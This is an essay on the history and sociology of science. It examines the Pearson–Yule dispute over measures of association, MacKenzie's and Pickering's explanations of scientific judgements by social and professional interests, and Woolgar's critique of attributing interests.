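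The statistician E. C. Snow made this point when Yule read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in April 1912. The correlation between the statures in one of Pearson's tables, calculated from the actual measurements, was 0.52. When Pearson sorted people only into taller and shorter, in six different ways, his coefficient was between 0.52 and 0.59. Snow worked out Q for the same six divisions and got values between 0.64 and 0.71, while the coefficient of colligation was between 0.36 and 0.42. Pearson's method was clearly the best way to estimate the correlation between hidden variables when those variables really were normal.

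### Yule's objections

Yule denied that there were continuous variables behind the smallpox data. The people who had died of smallpox were "all equally dead", and one unvaccinated person could not be more or less unvaccinated than another. Phi already gave the correlation between vaccination and recovery. Pearson's coefficient gave only a correlation between two imaginary variables, and no one could tell from four numbers whether their distribution was normal, as Pearson assumed.

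In the discussion that followed, the medical statistician Major Greenwood called the remark about the dead a "jibe". Doctors graded smallpox by how densely the spots covered the skin, from very sparse to running together, and the numbers of patients in each grade looked roughly like part of a bell curve. Vaccination also took better in some people than in others. Yule conceded that these points had some merit. But he pointed out that a patient's death depends on the strength of the attack as well as the strength of the patient, so Pearson's heading was already an interpretation. He added that most patients without a scar had never been vaccinated. Leicester had fewer vaccinated people than Sheffield because of a strong movement against vaccination, and there was no reason to think this movement had changed how well vaccination took in those who had it.

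Yule had a more damaging argument about eye colour, where a hidden variable is quite plausible because eyes contain more or less pigment. Pearson had used records that sorted eyes into eight classes from light blue to black, and had made a fourfold table by dividing light eyes from dark at a single point. If his assumption was right, the coefficient should not depend much on where he put the division. Yule tried sixteen combinations of dividing lines for fathers and sons and got coefficients from 0.27 to 0.58. For pairs of brothers, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.52. Pearson had published 0.55 and 0.52, at or near the top of each range.

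Yule treated the eight classes as an ordinary scale and estimated that the correlation between parent and child for eye colour was about one third, rather than Pearson's figure of about one half. He got the same result for coat colour in horses.

Yule's own coefficients varied with the dividing line too. In the brothers' table, the range of Q was as wide as that of Pearson's coefficient. Yule did not think this made either coefficient invalid. But Pearson had offered his as an estimate of one underlying correlation, and if the estimate changes with every division of a table, the table does not have the kind of correlation he assumed. Pearson himself had written in 1900, after testing his method on stature, that it was difficult to find material that followed the normal law. Yule complained that Pearson forgot this warning within weeks.

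Both sides were ill-mannered. In 1909 Pearson reproved the anthropologist Franz Boas for using phi, and in 1911 David Heron, who worked under Pearson, placed it among "methods which in no circumstances can give correct results". Neither Pearson nor Heron had recognised phi as the ordinary correlation coefficient, and Yule called the whole business a "comedy of errors". In his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule had covered coefficients of association only briefly because they were "still the subject of some controversy".

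Today the choice of measure depends on what the researcher is willing to assume. Epidemiologists usually report the odds ratio, *ad/bc*, which is about 19.5 for Sheffield. Q is the odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so the odds ratio also has the property that Yule wanted for his hospital. Statisticians use phi when a characteristic really has only two values. Psychologists use the tetrachoric coefficient for tests with right and wrong answers, because they assume that the ability behind the answers is continuous. Geneticists often treat a disease in the same way, assuming that it occurs when a continuous liability passes a threshold.

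### MacKenzie's two steps

In 1900 the mathematics did not require either approach. Statisticians knew what correlation meant for measurements, but they had to decide how to extend the idea to people sorted into categories, much as the fishing port had to decide what to do about the whale. In a 1978 article, and again in "The Politics of the Contingency Table", a chapter of *Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (MacKenzie 1981), MacKenzie asked why Pearson and Yule extended it differently. A contingency table, like the one for Sheffield, shows how many people fall into each combination of categories.

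MacKenzie first explains the two men's choice of measures by their cognitive interests. Pearson wanted to show how strongly people inherit all sorts of characteristics, including ability, which nobody could measure as they measured height. He therefore needed a coefficient that meant the same thing for every characteristic. Yule had no such programme, so he could use a measure that suited the table in front of him. MacKenzie then traces Pearson's cognitive interest to a social one. He argues that Pearson wanted to measure heredity because he was a eugenist, and that eugenics suited professional people, who owed their position to trained ability rather than land or capital.

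Either step could be true without the other. A eugenist from outside the professional middle class would have needed a common scale for heredity as much as Pearson did. And the professional middle class might have had good reason to like eugenics without this affecting how Pearson calculated a coefficient.

### From eugenics to the coefficient

Pearson said he wanted to deal with characteristics that were easy to observe but hard to measure. Yule noted that Pearson applied the new method almost at once to eye colour in people and coat colour in horses, and printed the results in the same tables as correlations for measured characteristics. For example, in his own journal, *Biometrika*, Pearson (1902) reported "coefficients of heredity" between parents and children of 0.514 for stature, 0.454 for arm span and 0.421 for the forearm. He then remarked that heredity seemed to weaken between a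 parent and a child of the opposite sex for eye colour, but not for body size. He could make that comparison only if the coefficients for eye colour and forearms measured the same thing.

Two years later, in *On the Theory of Contingency*, Pearson applied a single general scheme to recovery from smallpox, human eye colour, and the coats of thoroughbreds and pedigree dogs.

Pearson also used the common scale to argue about people. In a public lecture in 1903 he compared the inheritance of mental and moral characteristics with that of physical ones, and in another, in 1910, he compared the influence of heredity with that of upbringing. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, reports that Pearson found correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings for characteristics such as stature and eye colour, and of 0.00 to 0.11 for the effects of environment, such as a father's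 wages on his child's weight. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. Magnello thinks he relied too heavily on these figures, since the low ones could have resulted from how he constructed the variables. His argument also depended on treating all the coefficients as comparable.

One of Yule's complaints gives more specific evidence. In the 1903 lecture Pearson reported a correlation of 0.54 between brothers for eye colour, close to the 0.52 he had found in earlier data. But he had used one dividing line for the earlier figure and averaged the results from four for the later one. Yule estimated that the original method would have given 0.64. He noted drily that Pearson had cited the labour involved when he used fewer divisions elsewhere, but had found time for more when an adjustment seemed desirable. Pearson would have kept the higher figure if he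 had wanted heredity to look as strong as possible, but the lower one suited the aim of showing that heredity was about equally strong for every trait. Yule could not show that Pearson chose the method for that reason, but a research goal can affect a result through this kind of decision.

This is good evidence that Pearson's wish to compare heredity across characteristics shaped his choice of coefficient, but it is less clear that the wish came from eugenics. Pearson and his colleagues also studied the coats of racehorses, greyhounds and cattle, which had no bearing on the standing of professional families. A student of evolution would also want to know whether animals inherit colour as strongly as size. *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* (Pearson, 1912), which continued his work on fourfold tables, still appeared in a series called "Mathematical Contributions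 to the Theory of Evolution".

Magnello has long argued that historians exaggerate the role of eugenics in Pearson's statistics. In *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, she argues that the zoologist Raphael Weldon was the decisive influence. Pearson and Weldon met in 1891 and were soon seeing each other almost every day. Weldon brought Pearson questions about variation and natural selection that needed new mathematics. She also says that Pearson made his name by attacking the belief that all data follow the normal curve.

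This last point counts against Pearson's choice of coefficient and somewhat helps MacKenzie's case. Pearson had spent the 1890s telling people not to assume normality, but he assumed it when he needed a common scale for heredity. He admitted in the same memoir that he would have liked to do without the assumption, so it was evidently useful to him. But the normal curve also had a more ordinary appeal. Charles Sanger, who seconded the vote of thanks to Yule in 1912, confessed that as a mathematician he "liked to have a formula which gave rise to interesting mathematics". He thought statisticians were fond of the curve because their subject had grown out of the theory of errors in observation, where the curve belonged. Habit and taste of this kind could make the assumption feel natural to Pearson even without eugenics.

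In her 1999 article, Magnello also disputes MacKenzie's claim that Pearson's school used the tetrachoric coefficient mainly for eugenics and needed it for that work. She shows that the Eugenics Laboratory, which Pearson ran from 1907, relied mostly on family pedigrees and death rates and used correlation as a supplement. Its staff had collected more than five hundred pedigrees within about two years. She adds that the coefficient is valid only for normally distributed continuous variables, and that many variables in eugenic research would not have met this condition.

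Her evidence about the laboratory counts against the idea that its daily work depended on the coefficient, but it doesn't explain why Pearson invented the coefficient seven years before he took over the laboratory. The argument about validity is even weaker, because Yule's complaint was that Pearson used the method where its conditions didn't hold. Magnello says the laboratory used phi for true dichotomies such as vaccinated and unvaccinated. Yet Pearson had used that same example in 1900 to illustrate the tetrachoric coefficient, and his assistant was still denouncing phi in 1911.

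Yule's side also needs explaining, and his lack of a eugenic programme explains little, since many people without one never invented a coefficient. His paper gives a more positive reason. He kept returning to vaccines, hospital treatments and illness in schoolchildren because he wanted to compare places where officials had treated different proportions of people, and Q was the better tool for that. He also had a suitable audience. Aldrich (2010), in *Mathematics in the London/Royal Statistical Society 1834-1934*, describes a society that dealt mainly with economic and vital statistics. Yule was active in it, whereas Pearson never joined, and Aldrich observes that the society plays only a small part in MacKenzie's book.

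Pearson's and Yule's goals overlapped to some extent. Yule had also published on heredity, including a paper on Mendel's laws in 1907, when Pearson's circle was disputing how far those laws applied. Each man also had a professional interest in the method he had invented. That probably accounts for some of the bad temper of 1911 and 1912, but it cannot explain why they had invented different methods. Their training cannot explain this either, since Pearson had taught Yule. Their different research problems remain the best explanation, and this part of MacKenzie's account holds even if one thinks that Pearson took his problems from Darwin. The later history of the coefficient supports this explanation, since geneticists who want to compare the inheritance of different diseases still assume a hidden normal variable without sharing Pearson's politics.

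### From class to eugenics

There is less evidence for the claim about class. Pearson fits the description of a professional man. He was the son of a successful barrister and came third in his year in the Cambridge mathematics examinations. He qualified in law, hated it, and earned his living through his abilities as a lecturer and professor. A doctrine that ranked people by inherited ability would have flattered someone in his position more than it would a landowner or a factory owner.

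A fit between a man's beliefs and his social position does not show that his position caused his beliefs. MacKenzie recognised this difficulty. In *Hereditary Genius*, a 1981 review of MacKenzie's book, the geneticist Edwards pointed out that MacKenzie calls Pearson's intellectual position unique and concludes only that there is a "match" between his beliefs and social interests. Edwards admired the chapter on the contingency table, which he said broke new ground, but thought the social theory unnecessary because "where it is successful it is obvious". In his view, a man's background of course affects what he thinks, but this does not amount to a sociological theory.

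That is a little unfair to the chapter he admired. MacKenzie helps to explain why a mathematician who wanted to compare the inheritance of eye colour and height would treat death as a matter of degree, which is not obvious. Edwards's complaint has more force against the claim about class.

He pressed it with the case of R. A. Fisher, the next great British statistician and also a committed eugenist. MacKenzie suggested that eugenics had drawn Fisher into statistics and genetics, since little in his Cambridge course pointed that way. Edwards replied that Fisher had spent his school mathematics prizes on natural history books, including Darwin's works in thirteen volumes. On this account, Fisher's interest in eugenics grew out of an earlier interest in biology. MacKenzie allowed that most of what was new in Fisher's statistical theory did not come from eugenics. If Fisher could reach eugenics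 by reading Darwin as a schoolboy, so could Pearson, and then Pearson's class would have had little to do with it.

Magnello's evidence about the laboratory does not show that Pearson cared little for eugenics, since people can believe in a cause without wanting to run its institutions. He took the directorship as a favour to the elderly Francis Galton, who had founded the eugenics movement. After a year he offered to give it up, and he wrote that he would turn to astronomy if the work closed down. But he began a regular course of lectures on eugenics in 1908, and in 1911 he accepted the professorship of eugenics for which Galton had left money in his will.

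MacKenzie had an answer to the charge that Pearson was too unusual to represent a class. The book proposes tendencies in belief, which most members of a group need not show most of the time, and he thought an exceptional person might reveal such a tendency better than an average one. This is reasonable advice on where to look for ideas, but it has a serious weakness as evidence, because a tendency is a fact about a group, and no biography can establish that professional people were more inclined to eugenics than others were. That would take a comparison with people who stayed out of the movement, as it would for the phrenologists. Woolgar later made the more basic objection that analysts in such studies construct the interest and then treat it as a plain fact.

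Yule's case is a difficulty for the class explanation, because an interest he shared with Pearson by occupation cannot explain why only Pearson needed the tetrachoric coefficient. Yule too made his living from expert knowledge, as a teacher of statistics and the author of a textbook, and he had as much to gain as Pearson from a doctrine that honoured trained ability. He knew the statistics of heredity well enough to correct Pearson's figures, but he built no eugenic programme on them.

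## Research skills and careers as interests: heredity and particle physics

When class explained too little, the Edinburgh authors could turn to scientists' professional interest in their own skills and methods. A scientist who has spent ten years mastering a technique has reason to favor theories that would keep it in use. In his survey of the field, Shapin put studies of such "professional vested interests" under their own heading. He listed a dispute about heredity both there and under wider social interests, but he listed Andrew Pickering's study of particle physics only under professional interests.

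### Biometricians and Mendelians

Pearson and his friend Weldon led the biometricians, who studied heredity by measuring large numbers of animals, plants and people. William Bateson, a Cambridge zoologist, led the Mendelians, who took up Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas after botanists rediscovered them in 1900. MacKenzie's *Sociobiologies in Competition* (1981) describes how the controversy between the two groups broke up friendships and led to suggestions of fraud.

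The biometricians relied on Francis Galton's law of ancestral heredity, which predicts a child's characteristics from those of its ancestors. In the simplest version, the parents together count for one half, the grandparents for a quarter, the great-grandparents for an eighth, and so on. If a man's parents are on average two inches taller than the population, his grandparents one inch taller and his earlier ancestors average, the law predicts that he will be 1¼ inches taller than average. The law doesn't explain how height passes from one generation to the next.

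Mendel proposed a mechanism in which a pea plant carries two elements for each characteristic and passes one to each of its offspring. When he crossed round-seeded with wrinkled-seeded plants, all the offspring had round seeds, because the round element masked the wrinkled one. When he bred from these offspring, he counted 5,474 round seeds among 7,324, close to the three-quarters he expected. According to WUN (2015), a network of universities reporting on research by the historian Gregory Radick, Weldon thought Mendelians forced variable characteristics into over-simple categories and ignored the effects of environment and hereditary background.

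Weldon and Bateson had already quarrelled about evolution. Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* dates their dispute over variation to 1894, when Bateson argued that living things differ by distinct steps, whereas Weldon thought that species usually change gradually. The two sides met in public at the British Association's Cambridge meeting in August 1904. Bateson called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument", and Weldon dismissed Mendel's "cumbrous and undemonstrable gametic mechanism". Pearson proposed a three-year truce. By his own account, Bateson refused it and held up the volumes of Pearson's journal as proof of the biometricians' folly.

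### What each side knew how to do

MacKenzie and Barnes argued in 1975 that nobody could explain this controversy without sociological factors. Part of their explanation concerns professional skills. Biometry required mathematics that most biologists had never learned, so if Pearson was right, the study of heredity would pass to people who could calculate correlations. Mendelian research required careful breeding, good records and the ability to notice small differences, but little mathematics beyond simple ratios. Each side therefore had a professional interest in the theory that made its own skills necessary.

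These skills could also affect what a scientist counted as a finished explanation. Pearson wrote in 1898 that if Galton's law or something like it was correct, it would "embrace the whole theory of heredity". A statistician could be satisfied with an accurate description of the pattern, but a breeder would still want to know what the parents had passed on. In 1905 Arthur Darbishire, a zoologist who had studied under Weldon, thought it natural that the biometrician, as a mathematician, would study whole populations and the Mendelian, as a zoologist, would study individual organisms.

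But Darbishire was describing habits of thought, which need not serve an interest. Pearson's philosophy could have produced the same judgement, because he had already argued in *The Grammar of Science* (1892) that science describes and does not explain. To show that professional interest mattered as well, an analyst has to look at people whose training, philosophy and stakes did not all favour the same judgement.

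Weldon is a difficult case for MacKenzie and Barnes. He had studied some mathematics in London, but he took his Cambridge degree in natural sciences and taught zoology, much as Bateson did. In *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy* (1989), Olby doubts that an analysis built around Pearson and Bateson can explain why Weldon and Bateson disagreed. Weldon took up statistics after Galton's *Natural Inheritance* appeared in 1889, and published a statistical study of shrimps the next year. By 1900 he had a decade of work to protect. But he may have chosen statistics because he already believed in gradual evolution, in which case his belief led to his skills rather than the other way round.

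Olby notes that MacKenzie nevertheless gave skills more weight in his 1981 book than he and Barnes had earlier. MacKenzie concluded that the two sides' technical judgements partly reflected "the social interests of the groups of scientific practitioners with differing skills", but he allowed that personality and accident also played a part in individual cases.

Yule's case shows why interest explanations should be modest. He had worked as Pearson's assistant and had as much invested in statistics as anyone except Pearson. Yet in 1902 he argued that Mendel's laws and ancestral heredity were "perfectly consistent the one with the other" and might form parts of one theory. He saw new work for statisticians in Mendel's peas. In 1918 R. A. Fisher proved him largely right by showing that many Mendelian elements with small effects would together produce the continuous variation and family correlations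 that Pearson had measured. This made statistics more valuable to genetics. If the biometricians opposed Mendel to protect their skills, they misjudged what would protect those skills, so an analyst has to establish what scientists at the time thought would benefit their methods.

Shan thinks the two camps are partly an invention of historians. Besides Yule, he cites Darbishire, who came to defend both approaches, and Weldon, who left an unfinished book meant to reconcile Galton with Mendel. If the camps were that loose, their members agreed on less, and a shared interest has less to explain. But the people at Cambridge in 1904 evidently knew which side most of the speakers were on. In *Darwinians at War*, Nordmann argues that Bateson and the biometricians were all developing Darwin's programme but held incompatible views about how to do so, because *On the Origin of Species* had left both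 routes open. If he is right, both sides had respectable reasons for their views, and an interest explanation must not leave those reasons out. Professional interest could still have played a part, since people may prefer the route for which they are best equipped.

### Bateson's politics

MacKenzie and Barnes appealed to wider social interests as well as professional ones. They connected Pearson's belief in gradual evolution with his eugenics, since a planner would prefer change to come in small, predictable steps, and Bateson's belief in sudden variation with a conservative dislike of such planning. Barnes also explained Bateson's hostility to eugenics by the interests of people who depended on a traditional order of land, country life and scripture.

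Olby finds this hard to reconcile with Bateson's life. Bateson belonged to a rich, land-owning Anglican college, but he owned no land and was firmly agnostic. According to one biographical account, he came from a comfortable Liberal background among trading families in the north of England. He also disagreed with the old academic elite about whether women should receive degrees.

Supporting eugenics did not commit people to biometry either. The American zoologist Charles Davenport helped to edit Pearson's journal at the start, then became a Mendelian and one of the leading eugenists in the United States. The class explanation of this dispute is much weaker than the one based on skills, partly because it relies on inferring Bateson's interests from his college and his opinions.

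### Beans and converts

In 1980, the Norwegian philosopher and historian Nils Roll-Hansen used the controversy as a test case for the sociology of knowledge, and he thought the sociologists had failed the test. In his view, evidence and argument were enough to explain why Mendelism won. He later called an experiment by the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen the crucial one.

Johannsen bought a batch of beans and grew them separately, keeping track of each bean's descendants. Beans fertilise themselves, so the descendants of one bean form what he called a pure line, with nearly identical inheritance. In the mixed batch, heavy beans tended to have heavy offspring, as the biometricians expected. Within a pure line, however, the offspring of heavy and light beans had the same average weight. Suppose one line averages 40 centigrams and another 60. Two 50-centigram beans, one from each line, will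 look the same, but their offspring will average 40 and 60. A breeder who selects the heaviest beans from a mixture is therefore picking out the heavier lines, and once only one line is left, further selection achieves nothing. This was a serious problem for anyone who thought selection could keep shifting a population through small, continuous differences.

Roll-Hansen's explanation explains the eventual outcome better than it explains the leaders' positions, since competent people disagreed about the same bean experiment. Pearson and Weldon knew of the experiment and criticised it. Shan reports that their criticisms prompted Johannsen to develop his distinction between an organism's inherited constitution and its visible characteristics. Nordmann adds that Johannsen tried and failed to persuade both sides that their approaches were compatible.

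Barnes replied to Roll-Hansen within the year in "On the Causal Explanation of Scientific Judgement". As the title suggests, he kept to the rule of symmetry, under which sound judgements, like unsound ones, have causes. The rule doesn't establish that interests were among those causes. The best place to look for evidence of that is among people who changed their minds.

Kyung-Man Kim did so in *Explaining Scientific Consensus* (1994). He distinguished the leaders of each school from "paradigm articulators", researchers who extended a leader's theory without being expected to question it. In the passage that Shan quotes, Kim places Darbishire, Yule, Davenport and the American biologist Raymond Pearl around Weldon and Pearson. He attributed the consensus to such articulators, beginning with three who he thought had been converted by experiments on mice. Their agreement could settle the question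 for the field even if Pearson never conceded.

Pearl had trained in Pearson's laboratory and helped edit Pearson's journal. At an agricultural station in Maine, he then studied hens that breeders had selected for years to lay more eggs, and found that the selection had not raised production. He came to accept Johannsen's view, and Pearson removed him as an editor in 1910. His training and position gave him reason to stay with the biometricians, so his findings about the hens explain his change of mind better than his interests do.

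Darbishire's conversion to Mendelism is less certain. Weldon had him cross mice to test Mendel's theory, and Pearson later said that they had expected the results to count against it. In 1904 Darbishire told the Cambridge meeting that some of the results seemed to support Mendel. But Rachel Ankeny, whom Shan quotes, denies that he ever simply became a Mendelian.

Some younger researchers may have changed sides because they had careers to make and would gain by joining the winning side. But if investment in biometry explains why Pearson stayed and ambition explains why Pearl left, interests could have explained any choice either man made. Career interest would become a useful explanation again if, for example, researchers changed sides when Mendelian posts opened up rather than when new results came in.

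### Charm and colour

Pickering trained as a particle physicist before he joined the Edinburgh unit. In "The Role of Interests in High-Energy Physics", he examined a dispute that began in November 1974, when teams at Brookhaven and Stanford announced a new particle, now called the J/psi. It was more than three times as heavy as a proton and lived about a thousand times longer than physicists expected for its mass. Within weeks theorists proposed many explanations, of which charm and colour became the main candidates.

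Physicists already thought that protons and many other particles were made of quarks, which came in three types. Supporters of charm proposed a fourth, the charmed quark, which a few theorists had suggested years earlier for other reasons. The supporters said that the J/psi was a charmed quark bound to its antiparticle. It was too light to break into two particles that each contained a charmed quark or antiquark, so it could decay only by a slower route, in which the quark and antiquark destroyed each other.

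The colour model relied on colour, a property that physicists had already attributed to quarks. It is unrelated to ordinary colour and comes in three varieties, which cancel out in familiar particles. The model's supporters suggested that the colours did not cancel out in the J/psi. To decay into familiar particles, the J/psi would first have to lose its colour, which would take time. Most supporters of charm also believed that quarks had colour, but they thought it always cancelled out.

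In 1975, neither model fully fit the evidence. The charm model also predicted particles containing a single charmed quark, which experimenters had looked for and not found. The colour model predicted that the J/psi would often emit photons as it decayed, but experimenters saw too few. Pickering argued that theorists could have adjusted either model. Yet most physicists thought the charmed particles were still worth looking for, while they took the shortage of photons as a reason to abandon colour.

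Pickering concluded that charm won out over colour because more physicists could put their existing skills to use on it. He regarded expertise as an investment, which gives its owner an interest in work that uses it. Several groups could find such work in charm. Theorists who were trying to unify the weak and electromagnetic forces already wanted a fourth quark, because it removed a wrong prediction from their theory. Specialists in classifying particles could extend their tables to include it. Any theorist who knew how to calculate the energy levels of a hydrogen atom could do much the same for a charmed quark and its antiquark. Most of these physicists would have found much less to do on colour.

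The obvious rival explanation is that physicists accepted charm because the experiments supported it. During 1975, teams in Hamburg and Stanford found several particles with masses between those of the J/psi and a heavier relative. Supporters of charm had predicted such a family by treating the charmed quark and its antiquark like a small atom. In 1976 the Stanford experimenters found a particle about twice as heavy as a proton that contained a single charmed quark. It decayed into a kaon and pions. The theory had predicted a kaon because a charmed quark usually turns into a strange quark, which kaons contain. After that, physicists could believe in charm on the evidence, even if they had no professional stake in it.

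Pickering's explanation is therefore most useful for the period before the 1976 discovery, when many physicists had already turned to charm. Even then, the influence of the skills he describes is hard to separate from good scientific reasons. A model that many people can work on soon produces many predictions, and physicists reasonably prefer a model they can test. They may have chosen charm because it suited their skills, or because those skills let them find out quickly whether it was true. To tell these apart, one would need to find a model that gave many physicists work but kept failing its tests, and see whether they stayed with it.

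### Reading an interest from a career

Professional interests are easier to identify than class interests because scientists leave records of their work. Weldon's shrimp paper and Bateson's 1894 book appeared before anyone in Britain argued about Mendel, and Pickering could find out what a theorist had worked on before November 1974. An analyst can therefore describe a scientist's investment without relying on the belief it is supposed to explain. Someone could do the same for AI researchers, using their publications and job histories. Barnes had no comparable record to support the idea that Bateson was defending a traditional order.

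It is also easier to see how a professional interest could affect a judgement, because scientists use their skills to decide which problems to study and which results to trust. But because skills and judgements are so closely connected, it is harder to show that the interest caused the judgement. Someone who knows a method well may favour it from habit, to protect its value, or because long experience has shown that it is reliable. A list of publications is equally consistent with all three explanations. Pearl's work with hens is more informative, because it shows what a trained biometrician did when the evidence went against the approach he had invested in.

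## Woolgar's objection to attributing interests, and the replies

A list of publications can show what a scientist knew how to do, but the sociologist has to decide that the skill gave him an interest and that the interest affected what he believed. In "Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science" (1981), Steve Woolgar argued that sociologists made such decisions all the time and hardly ever examined them. The paper appeared in *Social Studies of Science*, which David Edge of the Edinburgh unit edited. Barnes and MacKenzie replied in the same volume, and Woolgar answered them.

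Two years earlier, Woolgar and Bruno Latour had published *Laboratory Life*, a study of a biochemical laboratory in San Diego. As Golinski describes it, they saw the laboratory as a kind of factory for "inscriptions", the visible traces that instruments produce and scientists use to persuade other people. Woolgar now looked at sociologists in much the same way. He drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded to study the everyday methods by which people make sense of one another.

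### How an analyst makes an interest

Woolgar's first complaint was that analysts construct interests and then write as if they had found them. His main example was MacKenzie's 1978 article on Pearson and Yule. To construct an interest from Pearson's letters, lectures and tables of figures, MacKenzie had to decide what Pearson was aiming at, what would have helped him achieve it, and which of his many aims were relevant to measuring association. Readers of a finished article see little of this work, because the interest is presented as an established background fact and the coefficient as its result.

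In his study of the controversy, *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, the philosopher Ylikoski (2001) traces two well-known charges to Woolgar's article. One is that sociologists treat interests as "unmoved movers", which cause beliefs but apparently need no cause themselves. By 1995 Pickering, who had earlier explained the success of the charm model by physicists' interests, was making the same charge. The other is that sociologists turn scientists into "interest dopes", who merely act out the interests of their class or profession. The term adapts "cultural dopes", Garfinkel's mocking name for the way his colleagues portrayed people as just following the rules of their society.

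The second complaint concerned how the analyst chooses a description. MacKenzie described Pearson as a eugenist and a member of the professional middle class, and both descriptions are accurate. But Pearson was also a socialist, a close friend of Weldon, a philosopher of science and a very good mathematician. A socialist might want a planned society, Weldon's friend might want evidence about natural selection, and a mathematician might enjoy a difficult integral. An analyst who already knows which coefficient Pearson chose can go through the descriptions until one supplies an interest that the coefficient would serve, and could do the same with Yule.

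Woolgar's third complaint was that scientists attribute interests to one another all the time, so a sociologist who does it is copying the people he is studying. Yule attributed an interest to Pearson when he hinted that Pearson found time for extra calculations when his results needed adjusting. Ylikoski quotes the geologist Edward Bullard, whose explanation resembles the Edinburgh school's, though he doesn't use the word "interest". Bullard wrote that professionals have "a considerable investment in orthodoxy". They have learned to interpret their data in the old way and have prepared lectures and perhaps written books, and changing their minds would mean admitting to "a partially misspent youth".

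Scientists usually attribute interests only to people they think are wrong. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay found that biochemists discussing their disagreements put their own views down to the evidence and their opponents' views down to personality, incompetence or ambition. Ylikoski thinks this pattern is common but not universal, since scientists sometimes accept that both sides had a reasonable case because the data were thin. Woolgar concluded that sociologists should study how people attribute interests, and what effect this has, instead of attributing interests themselves to explain beliefs.

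This objection was especially awkward for the Edinburgh school, because Bloor's rule of reflexivity required sociology to be open to the same treatment as science. The French sociologist Michel Callon (1984) made a related complaint a few years later in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*. He wrote that readers of such studies feel they are watching a trial of natural science with sociology as an unquestioned judge. He found this odd, since sociologists have never agreed whether to explain things by classes and interests or by norms and institutions.

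### What Barnes and MacKenzie answered

Shapin, who sided with Barnes, sums up the exchange rather unkindly. In his account, one side discovers that sociologists have been using theoretical entities such as interests, and announces with "gleeful despair" that nobody can give a definitive explanation of science. The other side is bemused that anyone expected explanations to be definitive or free of theory. On this view, Woolgar was right that analysts construct interests, but had found nothing wrong with doing so.

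Barnes called his reply "On the 'Hows' and 'Whys' of Cultural Change", and the distinction in the title is useful. Even an excellent study of how Pearson's contemporaries argued about his motives, covering who accused him of what and whether people believed the accusations, would not explain why he preferred the tetrachoric coefficient to phi. Woolgar was entitled to find the "how" more interesting, but he needed a further argument to show that nobody could investigate the "why".

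Ylikoski, citing Barnes's reply, accuses Woolgar of failing to distinguish between a person's interests, the person's beliefs about those interests, and what the person says about them in public. Someone may change what he says about his interests while the interests stay the same. In Ylikoski's analysis, a goal is up to the person who has it, but whether something serves that goal is a matter of fact that the person can get wrong. If Pearson wanted to compare the inheritance of eye colour with that of height, a coefficient on a common scale was in his interest, whatever he or MacKenzie wrote about it.

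This answers part of the first complaint, because MacKenzie did not invent the usefulness of a common scale. But he did have to decide that one of Pearson's goals was to compare characteristics, and that Pearson had this goal in mind when he chose his method. MacKenzie could still have constructed the goal. Ylikoski thinks people cannot be mistaken about their own goals, but a historian cannot ask Pearson, who died in 1936, what his were.

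MacKenzie titled his reply "Interests, Positivism and History". A positivist, in this sense, accepts a claim only if observation can establish it. Any attribution of an interest would fail that test, because nobody observes an interest, but so would most of what historians say about why people acted as they did. Historians ordinarily ask whether a claim about someone's purpose makes better sense of the surviving documents than rival claims do.

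Ylikoski answers the objection about unmoved movers by arguing that every explanation has to take something as given. Nothing in the method prevents interests from changing, and an analyst who explains a belief by an interest can go on to explain the interest, as MacKenzie did when he traced Pearson's technical goal back through eugenics to class. This only moves the problem, though, because the class interest is then left unexplained. Ylikoski defends the method in general, not every study that has used it. A particular historian may well have treated an interest as too obvious to need support.

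Against the charge that interest explanations treat people as "interest dopes", Ylikoski points out that such an explanation normally assumes a person who knows his situation and reasons about it. The charge would fit an analyst who thought that interests determined beliefs directly. It would be hard to say that interests determined Yule's beliefs in this way, since he had a large investment in Pearson's kind of statistics and defended Mendel anyway.

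Woolgar (1981) answered both men in *Critique and criticism* by distinguishing two readings of ethnomethodology. In ordinary usage, to criticize work is to complain that somebody has done it badly and could do it better, while to critique it is to examine what everybody doing such work takes for granted. MacKenzie could answer Woolgar's article with better evidence about Pearson if it was a criticism, but not if it was a critique, because he would still be attributing interests.

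### Is every theoretical term in the same position?

The most common reply to Woolgar is that all explanation relies on terms that someone could question in the same way. Mendel, for example, never saw the elements he used to explain the proportions of round and wrinkled peas. He constructed them for that purpose, and he could have described his plants in countless other ways. If that were enough to rule out an explanation, it would rule out genetics as well as sociology.

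The comparison helps the Edinburgh authors only up to a point. Mendel could check the consequences of his elements against seeds he hadn't yet counted. If his account was right, two-thirds of the round-seeded plants in the second generation carried a hidden wrinkled element, and the other third carried only round elements and would bear only round seeds. Of the 565 plants he raised from round seeds, 193 bore only round seeds, which is very close to a third, and someone who doubted that the elements existed would still have had to explain that number.

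"Interest" is a theoretical term, and attributing an interest may or may not imply much beyond the belief it is meant to explain. When MacKenzie said that Pearson wanted a common scale for heredity, he implied something about which results Pearson would print side by side and what he would do when two of them failed to match, and a reader can check both. When Barnes said that Bateson was defending a traditional order of land and scripture, it is much less clear what Bateson would have had to do for Barnes to be wrong. So the reply shows that attributing interests isn't illegitimate in itself, but it doesn't support any particular attribution.

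### A strong objection and a weak one

Readers can draw two conclusions from Woolgar's article. The strong one is that attributions of interests can never be justified, because the analyst could always have chosen another description. The weak one is that attributions are easy to fit after the fact, so a good fit is poor evidence that they are correct.

Gilbert and Mulkay came close to the strong conclusion in 1984. They argued that scientists give so many conflicting accounts of the same events that each account casts doubt on the others, and that the sociologist's account is just one more. According to Golinski, historians and some sociologists replied that when there are many possible accounts, one has to find a way to choose between them. This seems right. A court may hear five versions of a road accident and still find that the skid marks fit some better than others.

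The strong conclusion also undermines the argument for it. Saying that MacKenzie picked the description that made his explanation work attributes an interest to him, because it involves a claim about what he was trying to achieve and how the description served him. Presumably Woolgar thought this attribution was a good one. He could reply that he was only describing how such articles are put together and had no view about anyone's aims. But then he would have given no reason to suspect that MacKenzie chose his descriptions to suit the result, and without that suspicion the objection is much less worrying.

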